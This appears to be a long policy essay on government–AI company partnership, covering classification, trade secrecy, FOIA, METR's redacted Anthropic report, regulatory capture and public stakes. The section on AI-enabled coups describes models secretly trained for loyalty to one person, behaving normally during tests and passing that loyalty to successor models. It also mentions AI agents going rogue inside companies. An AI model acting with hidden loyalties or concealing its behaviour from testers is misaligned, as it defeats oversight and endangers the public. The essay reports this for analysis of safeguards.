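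Supporters argue that officials cannot govern a model they cannot inspect. By the same reasoning, voters would have trouble governing officials whose work they cannot inspect. Supporters can answer that voters rarely inspect anything themselves, but rely on courts, committees and journalists, and judge governments by results. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that democracies tend to outperform autocracies because voters can punish failure.

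Voters struggle to judge secret testing by its results. If nobody uses AI to attack a power grid this year, they cannot tell whether the testing prevented an attack or nobody attempted one. Secrecy can mislead officials too. Belfield partly blames it for the "bomber gap" and "missile gap", two American panics about falling behind the Soviet Union that encouraged the arms race. He recommends outside oversight, protection for whistleblowers and a culture of internal debate.

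### Protecting models from hostile states

A foreign state that copied a model's weights could run the model itself. RAND has defined five levels of security against such theft, and according to Belfield, no AI company had reached the third by September 2024. The third level would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but stopping the most capable states takes the fourth or fifth.

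Companies would find it hard to achieve high security alone. According to Belfield, high security at government facilities involves vetting employees' finances, drug habits and foreign relatives, having them work in cramped rooms without windows, and banning personal phones. Such rules would slow research and put off recruits, so each company has a reason to wait for its rivals to adopt them first. Adopting some of them voluntarily could also be illegal, because American employers cannot discriminate against non-citizens unless the government requires it.

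*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, and concludes that AI companies face threats from nation states that no single company can address. It recommends that governments share classified intelligence about those threats, pay for protections that a company could not justify commercially, and adapt personnel vetting to AI work. The experts ranked public–private security partnerships sixth among the field's most important priorities, and a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage first.

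Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI companies and governments and could profit from the advice. The paper discloses this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. The conclusion is also plausible even without the experts' support, since few companies in any industry could defend themselves against a determined foreign intelligence service.

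But states lose secrets too, as when Klaus Fuchs spied for the Soviet Union from inside the Manhattan Project. Dubach also doubts that the nuclear comparison fits, because governments could restrict the bomb by controlling uranium and plutonium, whereas thieves can copy stolen weights without limit and AI methods spread through published papers. Security therefore delays the spread of AI rather than preventing it, and perhaps only by months, judging by how closely DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed the frontier. Those months could be valuable. Aschenbrenner wants the leading country to be able to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems.

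The need for state help with security is probably the best supported of the five premises, but it justifies only a fairly narrow partnership. Police protect banks without helping to decide who gets a loan, and a government could protect AI companies in the same way. However, an agency that vets a company's staff and guards its buildings would gain some leverage over it.

### From public authority to a joint project

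Even if all five premises are true, partnership could still be the wrong conclusion, because it is only one way to bring AI under public authority. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) starts from a similar worry, that AI is a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs, but wants the state to take over the companies.

Aschenbrenner thinks regulation by statute may be appropriate if AI develops slowly, but he expects a period in which the situation changes every week and officials must make life-or-death choices from ambiguous data. He thinks governing AI would then be more like fighting a war than setting safety standards. His preference for a joint project over ordinary rules therefore depends on his forecast of how fast AI will progress.

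Belfield proposes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership". The United States, its democratic allies and companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and OpenAI would pool money and resources to build enormous computing clusters and train frontier models on them. The partnership would follow the example of the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin is the lead contractor and allied governments' shares of the technology and work depend partly on what they contribute. The clusters would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies.

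He considers full nationalisation very unlikely. Buying the companies would cost trillions, seizing them would provoke lawsuits, and the government has little recent experience of running anything comparable. These reasons concern feasibility, so they do not show that partnership would be more democratic than public ownership.

Belfield compares this allied project with a private one and a purely national one, and ranks the three on seven properties:

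| What the project should have | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Allied | National | Private |
| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Safety from accidents | Allied | National | Private |
| Little racing between rivals | Allied | Private | National |
| Low risk of violent conflict | Allied | Private | National |
| Low risk of misuse by its owner | Allied | Private | National |
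| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

These are Belfield's judgements, and he notes that researchers have reached no consensus. He supports partnership, yet he ranks a national project as worse than private companies on misuse, because a single government could use the technology to undermine democracy at home. His case for an alliance does not easily apply to a partnership between American companies and the White House, which is closer to what exists now.

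Belfield thinks allies would reduce the danger because they would expect information and consultation in return for their money, and could withdraw if they objected. This would make them a forum in Bovens's sense. However, the United States would probably still make the final decisions, so the allies' citizens would have to live with the choices of a president they could not vote for. Allies that depend on the United States for their defence might also lose a great deal by leaving.

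Belfield also defines a legitimate process partly as one that people can and do widely accept as fair and that distributes the benefits broadly. A generous project could meet much of that definition without giving anyone new rights to question or remove the people in charge.

### What the public wants

Recent American polls found strong demand for rules on AI. Austin reports that in a Wall Street Journal poll, 57 per cent favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards. A Quinnipiac poll found that 86 per cent would support independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

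Austin cites these figures without sample sizes or the full questions, and the wording could matter a good deal. "Federal regulation" might mean an act of Congress to some people and a presidential order to others. "Independent" standards could be independent of the companies, the White House or both. The question about a pause apparently combined AI development with data centres, so some of the support may have come from people who mainly objected to a data centre near their home. Quinnipiac's question was more demanding in one respect, because it mentioned a cost, although respondents did not have to bear it.

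None of the poll questions, as Austin reports them, covered who should do the governing. Someone who wanted safety standards could prefer an agency that worked closely with companies, one that kept its distance from them, or an expert body outside government. The polls therefore show a demand for rules but provide very little evidence about support for partnership.

The polls are more informative about whether elected governments follow the public's wishes. Austin describes an administration that favours acceleration over caution, while most people say they would accept slower progress in return for safety standards. This disagreement weakens the assumption that giving elected officials power over AI gives that power to the public. It does not show that the government lacks a mandate, since people choose a president for many reasons.

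A survey experiment could measure support for partnership more directly. Researchers could describe the same AI test to three randomly chosen groups, telling one that the company ran the test alone, another that an agency ran it under a confidential agreement, and the third that the agency acted under a statute and published its findings. Differences in trust would show how much people care about each feature. The results would still concern legitimacy in Weber's sense, and if people learned what the testers had found, their trust in the confidential test might change considerably.

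## What does secrecy do to public accountability?

Courts, legislatures and voters can judge a state–industry partnership only on what they know about it. Critics argue that a partnership combines state and corporate secrecy, so outsiders learn less than they would if either the state or the company worked alone.

### How the two kinds of secrecy combine

Classification hides what the state does by restricting information to cleared officials and contractors on national security grounds. Trade secrecy, which legally protects a company's confidential business and technical information, hides how the company's system works.

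Trade secrecy and government secrecy each leave some room for scrutiny. A company that sells a chatbot cannot stop researchers from probing it. *Trade Secrets and Deep Secrets* (Dreyfuss, 2024) explains that trade secrets also end lawfully when somebody else invents the same thing or works it out from the product. But some information that the public needs never emerges this way, including the algorithms and training data behind automated decisions about people. An agency that writes its own secret software can at least show all of it to an inspector with the right clearance.

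A partnership between the state and a company can block scrutiny by both researchers and inspectors. If an agency runs a company's model on a classified network, researchers cannot test that version, and an inspector may find that the agency never received the training data. Confidentiality terms can also stop each partner from disclosing what it knows about the other.

Suppose an agency uses such a model to choose which travellers to search, and one of them sues. The agency won't discuss its criteria because they are classified, and the company won't explain how the model ranks people because that is a trade secret. Both may be acting lawfully, but the traveller cannot find out whether the model made a mistake.

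In November 2024, after President Biden directed the security agencies to make more use of private AI models, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, warned that government secrecy could be added to company systems that were already opaque. It argued that most people never learn that a computer has made a choice about them. EFF expected the government to argue for classifying training data, and possibly for making companies keep their algorithms secret "under penalty of law". The confidentiality provisions in Executive Order 14409 mainly protect what companies show the government, so that part of the forecast has not obviously come true.

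Two days after President Trump signed the order, EFF analyst Matthew Guariglia told a House subcommittee that the problem extends to Congress. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (2026), he blames overclassification and overly broad protection of vendors' commercial information for thwarting congressional oversight. EFF has sued the government over surveillance for decades, so it knows the worst cases well but may be less interested in ordinary ones.

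The law professor Ashley Deeks describes a kind of obscurity that a disclosure rule cannot remove. In *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), a podcast about her book of the same name, the outer box is the traditional secrecy of national security work. The inner box, as Patel (2025) explains in a review of the book, is the opacity of AI itself. This opacity would remain even if an AI company disclosed all its trade secrets, because people with a complete copy of a model often still cannot say why it gave a particular answer.

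Deeks's inner box is also a problem for overseers inside the government. Courts and private lawsuits do less to keep national security agencies within the law than they do for other agencies, so the agencies' own lawyers do more of the checking. A lawyer can ask a human official for reasons, but it is harder to know which factors an algorithm weighs, or whether it learned to make predictions from what the Miller Center's *Losing public law values* calls "hidden hallucinations".

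### A journalist asks for a test report

Suppose a journalist hears that a government team has tested whether an unreleased model can break into power companies' networks. She asks for the team's report under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone the right to request records from federal agencies. The Act does not apply to companies, so she cannot use it to get the developer's copy.

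The agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has a report if doing either would reveal exempt information. If it confirms that it has one, it can still use the Act's exemptions to withhold it.

Exemption 1 covers records that officials have properly classified under an executive order in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. It would probably cover the parts of the report that describe how the model got into the networks. If the report belongs to the NSA, exemption 3 is even easier for the government to use. It covers information that another statute protects, and a 1959 law protects information about the NSA's activities in very broad terms.

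Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else, such as a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about stores' food-stamp revenue, the Supreme Court read "confidential" broadly. Information qualifies at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A confidentiality clause in a testing agreement can supply that assurance. An agency cannot contract out of the Act, but signing such a clause helps bring the developer's information within the exemption.

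The team's findings are harder for the agency to withhold, because the agency produced them. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Reserve could not use exemption 4 to withhold records of its emergency loans, reasoning that the Fed had not obtained the details of its lending from the banks. The agency in the journalist's case could reply that a list of the model's failures reveals how the company's safeguards work. The company can make the same argument, since agencies normally notify a business before releasing information it has marked as confidential, and the business can sue to prevent the release.

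If the agency refuses, the journalist can sue as well. The judge decides the matter afresh, and the agency has to justify withholding the report, usually by listing what it withheld and why. The judge may also read the report in private, even if it is classified. Congress gave judges that power in 1974, over President Ford's veto, after the Supreme Court had held that they could not review whether a document was properly classified.

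In practice, judges give substantial weight to officials' sworn predictions of harm to national security, and the journalist's lawyer must argue about a document that only the other side has read. Since 2016, an agency withholding information has had to foresee some harm from disclosure as well as show that an exemption covers the information. But under exemptions 1 and 4, courts generally do not weigh that harm against the public's interest in knowing. The judge also does not consider whether the test was any good or whether the company should have released the model.

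The journalist may still get something, because the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. She might learn the report's date and general method, which would at least let her ask better questions. Civil liberties groups have been making such requests for years. Toomey, of the American Civil Liberties Union, said the group made one request because the public knew almost nothing about the specific AI systems that agencies such as the FBI and NSA were using.

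She also had to hear about the test before she could ask for the report. Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) points out that requesters struggle to get secrets they do not suspect exist. A confidential testing agreement gives them little reason to suspect that a test took place.

### When can a democracy justify a secret?

Most people accept that a democracy may keep some secrets. Secret ballots protect voters, and police who announced their raids in advance would catch few suspects. The American benchmark for dangerous hacking ability, which Executive Order 14409 requires to be classified, is a good test case for the main philosophical accounts of when secrecy is acceptable.

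Immanuel Kant proposed a test in 1795. A policy that affects other people's rights is wrong if publicity would defeat its purpose, according to Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*. The test is hypothetical, so an official only has to imagine announcing the policy. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) contrasts Kant with Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian who thought an act could be right in secret and wrong in the open.)

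Whether the benchmark passes Kant's test depends on how specifically the official describes it. Publishing the questions would defeat their purpose, because developers could train models to do badly on them. But the government could safely announce that it keeps the questions secret so that nobody can prepare for them, as schools do with exam papers. The general description seems fairer, since Kant presumably didn't object to exams, but then his test permits a great deal. It would still condemn an official who set the threshold to spare a favoured company, because that works only if nobody finds out.

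In *Democratic Secrecy* (Thompson, 1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson asks for actual public approval of secrecy, but notes that officials cannot ask the public to approve a particular secret without revealing it. The public can, however, debate and approve the rules for keeping secrets, including who may keep what and who will review it afterwards. Pozen divides this process into three moments: citizens decide how much openness to give up, officials act under that decision, and citizens later evaluate the results. Similarly, the first reform principle in *Secret Law* (2018) is that the *scope* of secret law should not be secret.

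The benchmark does only moderately well by this standard. An elected president published the order, so since June 2026 anyone could find out that a secret benchmark would exist and which agencies would write it. But Congress has not voted on it, and the White House has not published the framework of rules around it. Evaluation may also come too late to be useful. The 2009 executive order on classification normally limits secrecy to ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive material, and by 2036 a test designed for 2026 models would be mainly of historical interest.

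The legal scholar David Pozen distinguishes secrets by their depth. A secret is shallow when outsiders know that officials are withholding something, even if they do not know what it is. It is deep when a small group of similar officials hides even the secret's existence. Most secrets fall between the two, depending on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

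On this account, the benchmark's existence is a shallow secret, so journalists can ask about it and legislators can demand a briefing. Its workings could include deeper secrets. If the NSA quietly raised the threshold so that one company's model fell below it, perhaps a dozen officials would know, and nobody else would have any reason to ask. Pozen thinks citizens cannot validly approve such secrecy even by vote, because they would be giving up their ability to govern themselves, much as if they had voted to abolish voting. At most, he accepts that a deep secret may sometimes be a lesser evil.

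Shallow secrecy does not guarantee good behaviour either. Condon points to shallow secrets that conceal illegal or potentially illegal government conduct. Everyone may know that a file exists without being able to prove what it contains.

The usual remedy is to share the secret with trusted overseers, such as a congressional committee. Rahul Sagar, a political theorist, argues in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) that the public then has to check the overseers without knowing what they know. A committee that had studied the benchmark could say that it was satisfied but not why, so voters could not tell whether it had read the papers carefully or barely glanced at them. Sagar expects little more from judges, who tend to defer to officials on security. He concludes that democracies end up depending on whistleblowers and leaks, which have the same weakness, since an anonymous leaker chooses what to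 reveal and may have an agenda.

Pozen is more hopeful about overseers. He argues that sharing a secret with different kinds of people makes it more democratic even if the public never learns it, because legislators and judges represent citizens differently than intelligence officials do. The two views are compatible, since ten overseers from both parties are probably better than two NSA officials but still a poor substitute for public knowledge.

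### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

A recent dispute over trade secrecy, which involved no classified information, shows how far an outside assessor can make up for missing evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, internal data on training and interviews with staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Most of METR's team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

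METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether important findings depended on the missing material. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

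Readers could still learn a fair amount. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk and listed in a table the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also published an analysis of benchmark scores, which estimated that Anthropic's progress was about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Changing one assumption about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the public evidence alone is consistent with quite different conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress. This may be the most serious loss for anyone trying to judge what happens next.

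METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts that the public would not otherwise have known about. According to Brinsa, the report Anthropic published in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. In the private version, the company was less certain. Its central estimate was just below double, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered an overall speed-up of more than double plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

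Because METR could announce the redactions, they were a shallow secret in Pozen's sense, and a legislature knew what to ask for. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee for business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report or a justification of each redaction. The company refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, repeated that the information was commercially sensitive and that releasing it could speed up other developers. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

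Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted the case for not publishing the material, but argued that the company could still give his committee a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December.

Byrne seems to have the stronger argument. If rapid AI progress is dangerous, a guide to speeding it up could do real harm, and Anthropic's commercial interest in secrecy may coincide with the public's interest. But this is a much weaker reason to withhold the evidence from a few legislators, who do not build AI models, than to withhold it from publication. Some risk would remain, since legislators' offices might leak or foreign spies might get into them. Outsiders also cannot tell, without reading the missing material, how much of it would help a rival and how much would merely embarrass the company.

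The committee has limited means of enforcing its request. It can call for papers, but the Commons has not fined anyone since 1666, so a refusal would mainly damage Anthropic's reputation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had published two weeks earlier, lists the lack of statutory powers to access models among the gaps in British policy. In the United States, Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

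Outside assessments do not always lose this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that apart from the redactions it noted, none of the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions. The report examined the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies, which a company can probably discuss more freely than its methods for making better models.

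### The case for keeping some things secret

Publishing everything about dangerous AI could defeat the purpose of testing it. A report that explained how a model broke into a power company would help the next attacker, especially if the company had not yet fixed the flaw. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* acknowledges that classifying a benchmark also stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. The article adds that this secrecy may keep developers without a security clearance from learning how their own models score. As a result, the engineers best placed to fix a problem might not know about it.

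Secrecy about software flaws also becomes less valuable as AI improves. Guariglia gives the example of EternalBlue, a hacking tool that the NSA developed and kept for its own use until hostile actors got hold of it. As AI makes flaws easier to find, more people will find the same ones independently, so a government that keeps a flaw secret gains less and leaves its own citizens exposed to more attackers. This is a reason to immediately tell the people who can fix a flaw, and to tell the public once it is fixed.

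Officials can often separate the dangerous details from the facts that voters need. Publishing a working exploit is dangerous, but it is usually safe to publish the number of models tested, the official who approved a release and the general reason for the decision. Even a score on its own, though, could help criminals choose which model to steal. Overseers with security clearances can examine what officials withhold and whether they have good reasons for withholding it.

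Delayed release can help answer Sagar's objection that nobody checks the overseers. A committee that expects the public to read its papers in three years has some reason to ask hard questions now. But the delay has to suit the technology. If models keep improving as fast as METR estimates, even a three-year delay would span several generations, and the people who approved the first might have left office before voters learned what they had approved.

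## Does partnership concentrate power or divide it?

Publishing every test result would not answer a second objection to partnership, which is about power. Governments and companies can check each other only while each can refuse the other. A company can turn down an unlawful request, sue, or tell the press. A government can investigate a company, prosecute it, or buy from someone else. Refusing costs more as each comes to depend on the other. The full argument runs as follows:

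1. People who abuse power usually need help from others, who may refuse.
2. Governments and AI companies can refuse each other today.
3. Partnership makes refusal more expensive for both.
4. Advanced AI reduces the number of other people whose help is necessary.
5. Partnership on advanced AI therefore concentrates power, even if everyone in it behaves well at first.

### Power that nobody has used yet

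Philip Pettit's theory of freedom explains why someone might object to an arrangement even when its members are behaving well. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in another person's choices. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the person interfering to take account of the people affected. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master never gives an unwelcome order, but he could, so the slave has to keep him in a good mood. A tax also interferes with people, but it doesn't dominate them if they can contest it in court and at elections.

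Pettit calls private domination *dominium* and domination by the state *imperium*. Supporters of partnership mostly fear dominium by unelected executives who set terms for everyone else. Critics reply that handing those executives' power to officials whom nobody can check only replaces dominium with imperium. Pettit wants a state strong enough to prevent private domination, with its powers dispersed and its decisions open to challenge.

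On this theory, an AI company's ability to refuse matters mainly for the sake of third parties, such as the people an agency wants to monitor with the company's model. The company's own freedom is a lesser concern, because losing a contract is far from slavery.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have objected that a power takes away very little freedom if its holder will almost certainly never use it, because freedom depends on the probability of interference. Pettit answers that people can lower that probability by flattering the powerful, but that this does not make them free. The disagreement matters less for AI than it might elsewhere, because a capacity that today's officials would never abuse passes to whoever wins the next election.

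### Checks inside the government

Officials can refuse each other too. Jon Michaels, an American law professor, argues in *Constitutional Coup* (2017) that federal agencies developed their own separation of powers. Congress let agencies make rules, enforce them and judge disputes, which combined functions the Constitution divides. Michaels thinks rivalry within the agencies partly made up for this. Presidents appoint agency leaders, but those leaders rely on civil servants they cannot easily dismiss, and outside groups can comment on proposed rules and sue over final ones.

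Privatisation weakens those checks. Contractors who want a renewal have good reason to please the appointees who award it, and the public has fewer rights to see their records or influence their work. Privatisation is supposed to shrink the state, but on Michaels's account it can strengthen the state's political leaders, because the people most likely to object no longer work there. (The "coup" in his title is this gradual merging of powers, and it involves no soldiers.)

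AI could take the process further. If an appointee wanted a list of benefit claimants who had criticised the president online, a tenured official could refuse and, at least in principle, keep her job, while a contractor's analyst who refused might lose the client. A model would refuse only if its developer had trained it to and nobody had since undone the training. Developers already give government testers versions with reduced safeguards, so undoing the training is technically easy.

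Michaels's argument applies best to a company that gets most of its income from one government, or expects to. A company with many other customers may find it easier to refuse the government than an official who depends on a salary does, and Anthropic did turn down the Pentagon's terms. Tenured officials can also obstruct policies that voters chose, so their independence doesn't always serve democracy.

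### What a coup would need

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, extends the concern from ordinary abuses to the seizure of a state. Coup leaders have always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers to use force and officials to keep the ministries running. The paper describes three ways AI could make those people unnecessary.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems openly trained to obey the country's leaders. Each replacement would remove someone who could have refused an illegal order, even though it might look like a sensible way to save money.

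Someone with control over training, such as a company executive, could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them. The model would behave normally during tests. If it then helped build its successors, it could pass this loyalty on to them, including versions the armed forces later bought.

The third route is exclusive access. Once AI can do most AI research, one project might pull far ahead of the others within months. A few people inside it could then use systems much better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design.

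Partnership could make each of these more or less likely. Military contracts put AI into jobs where blind obedience is dangerous, and classification limits who can search a model for hidden loyalties. But a government tester may be the outsider best able to find them, and a company that shares its strongest models with an agency no longer has exclusive access to them. The paper therefore recommends audits for secret loyalties, rules against AI helping with a coup, and access for several independent bodies. It does not recommend that governments and companies stop working together.

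Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, and the scenarios mostly assume AI that can replace soldiers and officials on a large scale. The historical part of the argument is stronger. Would-be dictators have often failed because subordinates refused to help, and the argument then requires only the modest claim that software is a less reliable check than many people with consciences and families.

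### A rough model of refusal

An abuse of power is less likely to succeed when it needs more people to cooperate. Suppose it needs *n* actors, each of whom independently refuses with probability *r*. The probability that they all cooperate and the abuse succeeds is (1 − *r*)^*n*. If *r* is 0.3 and there are four actors, such as a company, an agency, a court and a legislative committee, the abuse succeeds about 24 per cent of the time. If it needs only one actor, it succeeds 70 per cent of the time. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured *r*.

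Dividing power among developers can also raise the risk of a disastrous accident. If each of *m* developers independently has probability *q* of causing one, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*. With *q* at 0.05, the risk is about 23 per cent for five developers and 5 per cent for one.

A merger that left one developer and one party able to refuse would therefore cut the accident risk by about 18 percentage points but make an attempted abuse 46 points more likely to succeed. If an abuse and an accident would do equal harm, the merger is worse overall only if the chance of an attempted abuse exceeds about 38 per cent. If an abuse would do ten times as much harm, perhaps because it ended in a permanent dictatorship, the threshold falls to just under 4 per cent. People who agree on every probability could still disagree about the merger because they weigh the harm of an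 abuse against that of an accident differently.

The protection from having four actors also depends on their independence, and on all four being necessary:

| Who has to cooperate | Chance that an attempted abuse succeeds |
|---|---|
| Four independent actors, each refusing 30% of the time | 24% |
| The same four, when half the time a common pressure makes them all decide alike | 47% |
| Four actors that depend on the government, so each refuses only 10% of the time | 66% |
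| One actor, refusing 30% of the time | 70% |
| Any one of four interchangeable suppliers, each refusing 30% of the time | 99% |

Four companies that all need government contracts are barely a better safeguard than one company that doesn't need them. The situation in the bottom row is worse still, and it may describe the AI market fairly well. If one supplier refuses, officials can ask the next, so the abuse fails only when all four refuse. For work that any leading model can do, more companies could mean less protection, unless a company that refuses also tells the public what officials asked for.

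Dependence has the opposite effect on accidents. If five developers all use the same safety method, they will tend to fail together or not at all, so the chance of at least one accident falls from 23 per cent towards 5. (A shared failure could be much bigger, which the model ignores.)

However, the number of possible refusers can differ from the number of developers. If one project needed approval from three independent outside bodies, there would be one developer and four possible refusers. On the same figures, the accident risk would be 5 per cent and an attempted abuse would succeed 24 per cent of the time, the better figure in both cases. Joint projects should be designed to have this combination, but the outside bodies would have to keep their power to refuse once the project had become extremely powerful.

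### One Western project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) doubts that they would. Forethought, the research organisation that also published the coup paper, compares a single project with several on racing, security and concentration of power.

A single project would end the commercial race between Western companies, though teams inside it might still compete. Regulation could also slow that race without merging the companies. Rivalry has some safety benefits, because companies scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computing power could lengthen the American lead and leave time for a pause, but it could also prompt China to centralise its own work, and a huge project might be slow and bureaucratic.

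The effect on security is uncertain too. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but foreign spies would try harder to get in. If the project grew larger than all the separate ones combined, it might have more employees and buildings to protect than they would.

Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. No rival would have the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct, and it would have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else. It would also work more closely with the government, partly because several projects would have to share one president's attention. The project's charter could require outside checks or let companies sell access to its models. But the project or the government could reverse these policies, whereas a company in a competitive market has to serve its customers to survive.

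Forethought thinks centralising is "probably net bad", but stresses how uncertain this is and calls its analysis a rough research note. In the accident model, a single project is safer than five companies only if its own risk stays below about 23 per cent. A project racing China at full speed could conceivably exceed that, though five companies in the same race would become riskier too.

A later work-in-progress note from Forethought tentatively favours an *international* AGI project. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because an international project adds other governments that could refuse. Belfield prefers an allied project to a national one for the same reason.

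### When the regulator stops refusing

A company can also gain influence over the agency that oversees it. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulator's decisions towards the industry's interests. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because rules can keep competitors out.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and colleagues, draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials consider, 13 mentioned advocacy, and nine mentioned information management, or shaping what officials know. The interviews record what the experts think happens and cannot show how often these methods changed a policy. An agency may also follow a company's advice because the advice is good, so influence is not always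 capture.

A partnership makes it easier to set the agenda and manage information. Government testers rely on developers for access to models, technical explanations and sometimes future jobs, so a tester can come to favour the industry without taking a bribe or even noticing. An agency that must promote an industry as well as regulate it has a further reason to be lenient, and public ownership would add a financial one.

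### Public shares: income and control

Shares usually carry a right to income, through dividends or a rising price, and a right to control, through votes. A government can hold either right without the other, and recent government deals include examples of each arrangement.

The US government's stake of roughly 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel gives it a financial interest but almost no formal control. The agreement of August 2025 covers 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, with no board seat and no right to information, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*. By July 2026 the stake was worth $42 billion. President Trump announced that the country "fully owns and controls" its share of the company, as NDTV reported, but the government had agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, whereas an ordinary shareholder can vote against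 it. The deal may also weaken the other owners, since anyone trying to outvote the management now starts with about a tenth of the shares against them. Intel warned in its own filing that the holding "reduces the voting and other governance rights of stockholders", according to TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal*.

A government has other ways to use its influence. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby recounts a New York Times story that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel when they needed chips. Lutnick's department also runs export controls, so the executives had reason to listen regardless of the quality of Intel's chips.

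It is unclear how freely Intel agreed to the deal. An Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued in March 2026, alleging that the board had handed over $11 billion of stock for no meaningful return in response to "extortionary threats", according to The D&O Diary (2026). The Commerce Department moved the case to federal court in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* compares such deals with President Truman's 1952 seizure of the country's steel mills, which the owners successfully challenged in court. Today's companies have formally consented, perhaps sometimes under duress. A company that has signed an agreement is unlikely to challenge it, so that is left to shareholders like Paisner.

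The government's stake in U.S. Steel is the reverse of its stake in Intel. It is a single "golden share" that carries only governance rights, according to the investment bank Jefferies.

### The proposed stake in OpenAI

On 2 July 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5 per cent of the company, worth about $42.6 billion. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) explains that OpenAI would donate the shares to a public wealth fund, which would distribute the benefits to citizens, and that other AI companies would contribute similar stakes. Nobody had settled what voting rights the shares would carry. Even with full voting rights, a 5 per cent stake would give the government little power over OpenAI, because a nonprofit foundation owns 26 per cent of the company and legally controls it.

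Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary. According to Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (2026), Altman said a week later that there were "a lot of inaccuracies" in the reports. The article includes no corrections from him. The proposal was therefore still unconfirmed in July, and its terms were in dispute.

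A stake of this kind could influence officials more than it influenced OpenAI. Axios points out that the government would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Days before the report, it had persuaded the company to stagger one release. Senator Elizabeth Warren also worries that a government with money in an AI company would have a strong incentive to rescue it, according to Quartz. A small stake could give the public some income while making its regulator less willing to refuse the company.

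### The case for public equity, and against it

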